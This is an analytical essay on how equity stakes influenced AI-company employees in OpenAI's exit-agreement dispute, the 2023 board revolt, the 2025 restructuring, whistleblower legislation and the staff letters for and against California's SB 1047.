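Employees leaving OpenAI had the threat to their vested equity in writing, whereas an employee who signs a letter in favour of a bill can only guess at the chance of retaliation. For someone with $2 million of vested units who saw a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat, refusing to sign would have had an expected cost of $200,000, before any legal fees. OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity, but that would have been little comfort even to a leaver who knew it, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it.

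The threat worked on at least one former employee. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote after OpenAI released him from the agreement that he had signed it only to avoid losing his vested equity. He had kept quiet for a year, apparently without changing his views, and less than two weeks after writing this he signed a public letter about the risks of AI and the pressure on staff to keep quiet.

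The episode is much weaker evidence about whether equity changes what people believe. Kokotajlo lost confidence in OpenAI while most of his family's wealth depended on it, so a large stake evidently does not always make people loyal. But he and Hilton are publicly known because they were critical. A colleague who had grown more optimistic as the units rose in value would have signed without a struggle and gone unnoticed. No one surveyed OpenAI's staff before and after they received their equity, so there is no way to count such people.

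The agreements also distorted what outsiders could learn from former staff. They silenced people with complaints and had no effect on people without any, so public comments from former employees would have sounded favourable whatever most of them thought. Under the non-disparagement clause, former staff could still support a safety law in general terms, but they could not describe what went wrong at OpenAI, which is mainly what would have made them useful to legislators.

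### Who could sell, and how much

In June 2024 the dispute shifted from who could keep their units to who could sell them. CNBC had reported that OpenAI set lower sale limits for former employees and held separate sales for people at competitors. Even if everyone had sold at the same price, as OpenAI said in its defence, these rules could treat people very unequally. A current employee could sell $10 million of units at once, while a former employee limited to $2 million per sale would need five sales to sell the same amount, or about five years if OpenAI held one a year.

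Former staff worried even more about a clause in a document related to Aestas, which let OpenAI force anyone who had left to give up their units for cash at "Fair Market Value", at any time and at its sole discretion. Employees had told the US tax authorities at the time of each grant that the units' fair market value was $0. Some former employees asked the company whether this meant that it could take their equity for nothing. A value of $0 on the day of a grant would not normally determine what the units were worth years later, but people with millions of dollars at stake wanted a definite answer. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

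OpenAI's rules for people at competing companies also raised a legal question. California has long refused to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission voted to ban such agreements nationally, including terms that penalise a worker for taking a job with a competitor. One lawyer told CNBC that there was a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit against OpenAI on these grounds. A federal court in Texas struck down the national ban that August, before it took effect.

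OpenAI reversed most of the rules within two weeks of CNBC's report. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and that people at competitors could join the official tender offers. It also promised not to enforce any clause that forced people to sell at fair market value, and said it would rewrite its documents to match.

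Current staff kept one advantage. OpenAI would give them priority if people offered more shares than investors had agreed to buy, so former staff might not be able to sell as many as they wanted.

The new policy did not cover "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give vested equity to charity and claim a tax deduction. OpenAI had warned that it would probably limit these rounds to current staff. In November 2025, roughly 18 months after first promising a round, it told current and former staff that they could donate again, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). Employees who wanted to use their equity to fund a cause, including work on AI safety, had therefore also depended on the company's timing.

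The dispute also damaged OpenAI's standing with its staff. Threatening people's equity may keep them quiet for a time, but it can also turn them into critics once they learn of the threat. One employee who resigned in June wrote on an internal channel that his trust in the company's leaders was "completely broken". He asked how Altman expected people to trust him to develop AGI safely after failing at the more basic task of not threatening departing employees.

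### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they wrote, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were still legal.

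The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments. One was to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risks, and not to retaliate against them by interfering with their vested equity. The others were to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, to allow open criticism, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

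Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four of the current OpenAI employees. One would expect this gap between private views and public statements if employees were afraid to speak. OpenAI had dropped its threat to vested equity less than two weeks earlier, but these employees could still lose their jobs and their unvested equity. The only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind, whose staff don't need permission to sell their vested shares. That is consistent with employees speaking more freely when their employer doesn't control the sale of their shares, but one person is far too few to support a conclusion.

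In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive the rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

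The complaint concerned reports to regulators, which companies have much less freedom to restrict than criticism in the press. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding reports to the Commission about possible breaches of securities law. Imposing an agreement that would impede such reports is a violation even if it never deters anyone. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

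### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, included whistleblower protections. A year later, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or a manager. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports, so a company could not lawfully use an exit agreement to block them.

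The protection is also narrow in other ways. Sayidali and colleagues note that a danger counts only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

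Six senators, three from each party, introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince legislators that such a law was needed. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees who claim retaliation would have to show only that their report contributed to the company's action against them. OnLabor, a labour law blog, considers the bill better than California's law because it protects more people and a wider range of disclosures.

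The standard of proof could matter as much as the scope. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other employees may still conclude that objecting is risky.

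The federal bill has made little progress on its own. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action since May 15, 2025, when the Senate referred the bill to a committee. Also in June 2026, the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The whistleblower protections can become law by this route only if the final text that both chambers approve includes them.

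Even if Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees who lose equity may not be able to recover it. The bill provides for reinstatement, damages and double back pay, but does not mention equity. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think a court would probably let employees recover lost vested equity. They warn that courts have disagreed about unvested equity and have often treated its value as speculative.

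Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, double back pay for a year would come to between about $480,000 and $620,000, less than a third of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Gitau and colleagues propose explicitly counting equity in back pay. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding one sentence that would make an equity clawback an unlawful form of retaliation.

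The bill would also leave some pressure on staff in place. An employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it could still ask people to sign one. Many would keep quiet because they did not know the agreement was unenforceable, or could not face a lawsuit to prove it. Some also have worries unrelated to equity. Gitau and colleagues note that many employees of AI companies are on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job could force them to leave the country.

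The bill also would not clearly have protected Kokotajlo's public warnings, because it covers reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not statements to the press or the public. It is even less likely to protect an employee who signs an open letter supporting a safety bill, because an opinion about legislation does not disclose anything. California's labour code forbids employers to coerce employees' political activity by threatening their jobs, but it is much less certain whether that would help someone whom the company quietly left out of a tender offer.

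## Two disputes over control of OpenAI, in 2023 and 2025

Two disputes over control of OpenAI affected everyone's equity at once, whereas the company's exit agreements threatened the equity of one departing employee at a time. In November 2023, almost all the staff demanded the return of the chief executive, whose dismissal had endangered a share sale. In 2025, a small group of former employees opposed a restructuring that would probably make OpenAI's equity more valuable, even though at least one of them still had much of his savings in that equity.

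### The revolt of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and three researchers resigned after him.

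Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman a research team of their own and promised jobs to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them. On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 signatures from a staff of about 770. The total eventually reached 745, or 97% of staff. By Wednesday Altman had his job back, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

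Employees also stood to lose the pending sale of some of their PPUs to Thrive Capital and other investors at an $86 billion valuation. Fortune (2023) reported that week that the offer was due to end in early December, that the investors had not yet paid, and that the deal had almost no chance without Altman. The South China Morning Post reported that Thrive was still pursuing the deal, but on the assumption that it could bring him back. Bloomberg reported that the sale went through at the same valuation after Altman returned.

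### How much the money explains

The most direct evidence of a financial motive comes from interviews that Business Insider conducted with current and former staff soon afterwards. DailyAI's summary of them, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), reports that employees did not want to work for Microsoft, partly because they thought it bureaucratic and partly because they stood to lose the money they expected from the sale. Wccftech, reporting on the same interviews, wrote that a former employee had called the threat to move a bluff. Business Insider also found that long-serving employees with the most equity at stake had drafted the letter.

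However, the December sale cannot explain most of the other signatures. OpenAI had about 400 employees when staff sold units at a $27 billion valuation in spring 2023, so at least 370 of the 770 people there in November had joined within the previous few months. They had nothing to sell yet because their units vested in yearly installments. Only about 25 employees declined to sign, so at least 345 of these recruits must have signed.

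Recruits with no stake in the December sale could still lose a large sum in the longer run. Best of AI, another summary of the interviews, gives a typical equity package as $2 million over four years. If OpenAI had granted such a package at the $27 billion valuation, it would have been worth about $6.4 million at $86 billion, provided the company survived until the units vested.

Employees who threatened to leave may not have expected to lose the value of their equity, so the threat is weak evidence against a financial motive. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, although some employees doubted that it would. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, guessed at the time that Microsoft would replace the lost PPUs of key staff with its own stock, in packages of more than $10 million for people with several years at OpenAI. If the threat was a bluff, signing it was a way to protect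 the PPUs.

Signing also became more attractive as the number of signatures grew. If most engineers left, the units of anyone who stayed would be worth very little. Even an employee who thought the board was right had a financial reason to join a majority that looked likely to win.

### Loyalty, pressure and the board's silence

The signers gave a different reason for their threat. They complained in the letter that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations against Altman, PYMNTS reported. Many of them liked him and credited him with the company's success, and they had to choose between him and directors they barely knew who would not explain themselves.

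Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, explained the decision publicly the following May. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright. Some employees might have hesitated to sign if they had heard this in November. Toner also said that staff were told the only alternative to Altman's return was the destruction of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose him. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the revolt, replied that a law firm's review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about safety or finances. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. That percentage does not refute Toner's point about fear, because frightened employees would have signed too.

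The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner was among the few who did not sign. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. He recalled pressure to sign, and Wccftech reported that other employees did too. With 745 names on the letter, anyone at OpenAI could work out which 25 or so employees had not signed, and Altman was likely to be in charge again within days.

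Two of the people who signed the letter had helped bring about the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter three days later and publicly regretted what he had done. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, who also signed. In 2026 she testified that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

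In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another co-founder, that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Sutskever thought that destroying the company would be incompatible with its mission. He recalled that Toner had told the executives it could be compatible. His lawyer would not let him say how much his stake was worth, but he confirmed that he still had one and that it had risen in value since he left. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His denial may be true, but he had a financial interest in the company when he made it.

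The journalist Keach Hagey wrote in a 2025 article adapted from her book *The Optimist* that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the dismissal. He corrected this in his testimony, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Sutskever had worked with the staff for years and knew about the share sale, but he did not foresee their revolt. If they had been thinking of little except their equity, he might have been expected to predict it.

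Fear that the company would collapse is hard to separate from a financial motive. In a collapse, employees would have lost their equity, their colleagues and a project that many of them considered the most important in the world. Because 97% of employees signed, there are too few non-signers to tell whether people with more equity were more likely to sign. Money probably mattered a good deal to the long-serving employees who drafted the letter. Recent recruits may have signed just because the board stayed silent and everyone else was signing.

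### What the 2025 restructuring meant for equity

After Altman's return, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business, and investors' and employees' returns from it were still capped. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control. The plan needed approval from the attorney general of California, who oversees charitable assets there, and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

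For staff, the main attraction was that ordinary shares have no cap. Altman told employees in May 2025 that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". If a unit had, hypothetically, a 10% chance of paying $1,000 and a 90% chance of paying $50, its expected payout would be $145. A $500 cap would lower that to $95 by halving the payout in the unlikely case that the company did extremely well, so removing the cap would raise the expected payout by more than half. The actual gain depended on how close the caps were to taking effect and on how many shares OpenAI gave for each unit.

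Under the old structure, profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, so removing the caps benefited staff and investors partly at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit received shares as compensation. They amounted to 26% of the company when the restructuring took effect in October 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI did not break down that 47% further.

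Staff therefore had a financial interest in how large a share the attorneys general demanded for the nonprofit. If it had received 31% instead of 26%, with everyone else giving up the same proportion, every other stake would have shrunk by about 7%. An employee with $11 million of equity would have lost roughly $740,000.

Investors had also made part of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank conditional on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). SoftBank had announced that it could otherwise cut the round to $20 billion. Losing that money would probably have slowed OpenAI's growth and lowered the price of its equity.

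It is hard to tell how much the restructuring added to that price. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $500 billion in the $6.6 billion staff share sale that October, which closed before the attorneys general approved the restructuring. Buyers may have expected the approval, but revenue was also growing quickly and investors were paying more for AI companies in general.

### Former employees against the plan

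On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as "friends of the court", outsiders who offer a judge information or arguments. Musk, who now runs a competing AI company, accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. OpenAI had released former staff from their non-disparagement terms the year before, so the twelve could describe what they had seen at the company.

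Their brief accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Most of them had worked on AI safety or policy. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit agreement, and Jacob Hilton, who had signed his only to keep his equity. In a separate declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his role in those agreements. Markov had come to think OpenAI's charter, its published promise to put humanity's interests first, was a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic recruits.

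Twelve days later, more than 30 people published an open letter urging the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring, demand more information and make sure that the nonprofit kept control. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and nine former OpenAI employees. Five of those nine had also joined the brief, so sixteen former employees joined the brief, the letter or both. The signers also warned that the plan would take away the attorneys general's power to oversee OpenAI, which makes this dispute closer to a question of regulation than the one over Altman's job.

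OpenAI replied to the brief that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would not change. It answered the letter in similar terms, adding that the nonprofit would grow with the business. Both times it noted that it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The suggestion that they might have a stake in a competitor was fair in Markov's case, because he had joined Anthropic, but wrong about the open letter. According to Goldman, the letter's organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

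Markov said he stood to lose "a lot of money" if Musk won, because a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. He is the only one of the sixteen whose holding is clear. Kokotajlo and Hilton both kept their units when they left, but either could have sold some or all of them to SoftBank at the end of 2024. Anyone who had sold everything would have lost nothing if the restructuring failed.

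Markov's interests were also more mixed than he suggested. Anthropic pays its engineers largely in equity, which might rise in value if OpenAI ran into trouble. His savings in OpenAI and his job at Anthropic partly protected him whether OpenAI did well or badly.

One more name on the brief, like one more on a letter about a bill, could barely change the value of OpenAI's equity, so signing was likely to cost former employees much less than one might expect from the size of their holdings. They probably had more reason to worry that OpenAI would make it harder for them to sell, although it had promised in 2024 to treat them almost the same as current employees.

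### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI conceded the main point soon after the letter appeared. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. On October 28, the attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead, with conditions.

The nonprofit alone appoints the new corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board. On matters of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In principle, then, the value of staff equity should not influence whether OpenAI delays a dangerous model.

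How well this works depends on the directors, most of whom sit on both boards. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped organise the open letter, discussed that overlap in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, but he thought the campaign against the original plan had probably worked. The sixteen former employees were a small part of that campaign. California charities and labour groups had also lobbied the attorneys general, mainly to make sure the nonprofit received a fair price for what it gave up.

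Staff benefited from the compromise because they got shares without a cap and OpenAI met SoftBank's deadline. The former employees had opposed the loss of nonprofit control. Once OpenAI dropped that part of its plan, their position conflicted less sharply with the value of the equity.

### Executives' stakes at the 2026 trial

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the mission to enrich themselves, which made the executives' wealth a subject of testimony. Brockman testified that he had put none of his own money into OpenAI, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His stake was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of OpenAI's valuation at the time.

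The lawyers also produced Brockman's private journal. In 2017, before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, he had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he had not given most of his stake to the nonprofit. The entry is unusually direct evidence that someone with power over OpenAI's structure was thinking about what he might earn. But this doesn't mean that money decided everything he did, and in November 2023 he quit OpenAI even though he had a fortune in it.

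Personal gain alone does not easily explain Altman's role in the restructuring, because he has said publicly that he owns no stake in OpenAI, according to Quartz. He may have hoped to receive one later, or may have cared more about running a powerful company. The verdict on May 18, 2026, did not settle the question of his motives, because the jury found for OpenAI on the ground that Musk had sued too late.

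One witness's testimony helped explain why former staff might have opposed the plan. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Campbell, apparently the Rosemary Campbell who signed the brief, agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Someone who believes this has little reason to think raising more money from investors will make AI safer. Brockman and many current employees presumably believe the opposite, and their equity is worth more if investors agree with them.

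### Staff who stayed and staff who left

Markov's case shows that people with a lot of OpenAI equity do not always support whatever would raise its value, but it does not show how common this is. The sixteen who spoke out were a small share of the people who had left OpenAI, and most had worked on safety or policy, which made them more likely to object than other former employees. Those who were happy with the plan had no reason to write to an attorney general.

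Current employees may have been less enthusiastic about the restructuring than the 2023 letter suggests. Its 745 signers asked for Altman's return, not for an end to nonprofit control. An employee who disliked the 2025 plan could have kept quiet for fear of being fired or left out of that October's share sale.

Some people may have been on both sides. Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI in November 2023, and several others who joined the brief left during 2024. Only about 25 employees did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return, so some of those who later opposed his restructuring had probably signed it. If they had kept their units, giving up equity could not explain their change of position. They no longer depended on OpenAI for a job, but they had also learned about the exit agreements and heard Toner's account of the dismissal. Markov's declaration suggests that the exit agreements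 mattered most to him.

A better test of the effect of equity would compare former employees who had sold all their units with those who had kept them, because both groups had left the company. But that would require knowing what each person still owned in April 2025, which is clear for only one of the sixteen, Markov.

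## The employees' letter supporting California's SB 1047

Unlike the two disputes over control of OpenAI, SB 1047 was directly about regulation. It would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. In September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it, and 37 of them worked at companies that opposed the bill. The letter is limited evidence that people with a financial stake in AI will back rules that could cost them money, because the bill probably threatened their equity less than the companies' objections suggested, and the signers were far from a typical sample of staff.

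### What the bill would have cost developers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy of the plan. The developer would also have needed to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

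The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance.

For a company that spends $100 million on a single training run, auditors and paperwork are a minor expense. The fines were also limited. They applied only if a violation caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, and they were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A first fine for a model that cost $1 billion to train could reach $100 million. OpenAI's tender offer earlier that year had valued the company at $86 billion, so that fine would have been about 0.12% of its value. The share for an employee with $2 million of equity would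 have been roughly $2,300.

Shareholders had more reason to worry about lawsuits and delays. On top of the fines, the attorney general could seek an injunction and damages, including punitive damages. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers and let courts disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying. A court order that delayed a new model for several months could hurt a company whose valuation depends on rapid growth. Any estimate of how far investors would have marked down the shares is guesswork, but a developer that already tested its models carefully had less to fear.

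Employees stood to gain directly from the whistleblower clause, which would have barred developers from preventing or punishing reports to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. Employees could have reported a breach of the bill's safety rules, or any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The clause extended to contractors and, unlike the main protection in SB 53 a year later, was not limited to staff who manage safety risks. Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who complained. The clause did not protect people who criticised their employer in the press or in an open letter, and it did not mention lost equity.

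Employees had helped bring about this clause. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that the Assembly's privacy committee recommended wider protections in June 2024, shortly after staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a quote from the letter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because people in the industry felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

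### Where the companies stood

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on open models such as its own Llama, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. Both companies wrote before the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it in mid-August. He dropped a planned regulator and the threat of prosecution for perjury, and he softened the duty on developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

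OpenAI still opposed the bill after the amendments. On August 21, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. State filings showed that OpenAI and other technology companies had also hired lobbyists to work on the bill, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

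Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, including dropping the new regulator. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill.

Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI held equity in a private company with one line of business, yet the two companies took opposite sides on the bill. A large stake in an AI developer evidently doesn't determine which side a person or company will take. Anthropic may have expected to gain on competitors that tested less, or its leaders may have worried more about the risks.

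The bill's opponents said little against its whistleblower clause. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft hardly mentioned it in their long letters to legislators. When asked, OpenAI said its policy already protected employees who raised issues, including with government agencies.

### Two former employees answer OpenAI

The day after OpenAI declared its opposition to SB 1047, two former employees replied in a public letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so. They were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying. They complained that OpenAI had threatened them with the loss of millions of dollars in vested equity when they left. They also alleged that an early version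 of GPT-4 had been deployed in India in violation of OpenAI's safety procedures. Kokotajlo told CalMatters that Microsoft had given the model to a few thousand users there without approval, and that SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also argued that OpenAI and its competitors had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. If they were right, the cost of testing cannot explain OpenAI's opposition. But a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, and nobody can sue it for damages if it does, so shareholders might reasonably object to a law even if it required nothing new.

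They dismissed the warning that engineers would leave the state. OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act, they wrote, and had stayed in Europe. The bill would have applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Congress had shown no sign of passing federal rules, and any it did pass could override California's. An OpenAI spokesperson called the letter a "mischaracterization of our position", Digital Trends reported.

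Kokotajlo had kept his vested units after refusing to sign the exit agreement, and OpenAI's next big share sale was still months away, so he was probably campaigning for a bill that could have reduced the value of most of his family's wealth. But in April he had been ready to lose all of those units, so a small fall in their price was especially unlikely to change his views.

### Who signed in September

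The employees' letter appeared on September 9, when the bill had passed both chambers (by August 29) and awaited Newsom's decision. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, the signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. They called the bill a meaningful step forward but did not claim it was perfect.

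Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers. It repeated the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other 76 included former employees, anonymous signers and staff of companies that had not opposed the bill. Only about a third of the signers are known to have contradicted their current employer.

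The number of signers later passed 120. In a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsoring groups described them as "120+ employees at frontier AI companies". This description omits that many of the best-known signers were former employees. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Jan Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI.

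Two other prominent signers agreed with their employers about the bill. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, presumably owned far more equity than most signers, but his company had already come to favor the bill. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner had endorsed the bill two weeks earlier.

Some AI company staff publicly opposed the bill. An open letter called *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* listed 228 signatures by mid-September, though at least four people appear on it twice. Most of the signers were start-up founders, investors and academics. Five listed one of the bill's three large opponents as their employer: Lukasz Kaiser at OpenAI, three people at Meta and one at Google. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University.

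| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Current staff who signed in support | Staff who signed for a veto | Staff equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | opposed | 15 | 1 | private; sales need the company's consent |
| Google DeepMind | opposed (Google) | 19 | 1 (listed under Google) | listed Alphabet shares |
| Meta | opposed | 3 | 3, plus LeCun | listed shares |
| Anthropic | cautious support | at least 1 | 0 | private |
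| xAI | support (Musk) | at least 1 | 0 | private |

None of the five gave a reason beside their names. LeCun objected publicly that the bill would kill open-source AI, and many other signers of the veto letter agreed. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, wrote that the risk would become too great for large organisations to release their models openly. This is a real policy argument, but it would also come easily to people whose employers give models away or sell the chips that run them.

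Several start-up founders complained that the bill would entrench the biggest companies, and one signer accused its supporters of hoping to profit from it. If these critics were right, engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a financial reason to want the bill. The leaders of both companies lobbied against it, which suggests they disagreed.

### What 37 signatures reveal about everyone else

OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees by the end of 2024, so its 15 signers were probably less than 1% of its staff. Google DeepMind's 19 signers would be a similar share if it had about 2,500 employees. Meta had tens of thousands of employees, most of whom did not work on AI models, so the percentage of its staff who signed, three people in all, would tell readers very little.

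People at Google DeepMind had much less reason to worry about their vested shares, which they could sell freely. If worry about equity had been the main reason OpenAI's employees stayed quiet, Google DeepMind's staff would probably have signed at a far higher rate than OpenAI's. But fewer than 5% of them signed, since its signatories would have made up 5% of a staff of 380, and its staff was much larger than that. This is weak evidence that equity made little difference. OpenAI's employees also had a fresh grievance over their exit agreements, which may have led some of them to sign and hidden the effect of others' fear for their equity.

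The bigger difficulty is that the signers selected themselves. They had heard about the letter, cared about the bill and were willing to say so. Researchers who work on AI safety were more likely than salespeople to meet all three conditions. If 10% of OpenAI's 2,000 employees supported the bill, the 15 signers would be 7.5% of its supporters at the company, and if 60% did, they would be 1.25%. The letter is equally consistent with both cases, so it cannot show whether support for the bill was rare or common.

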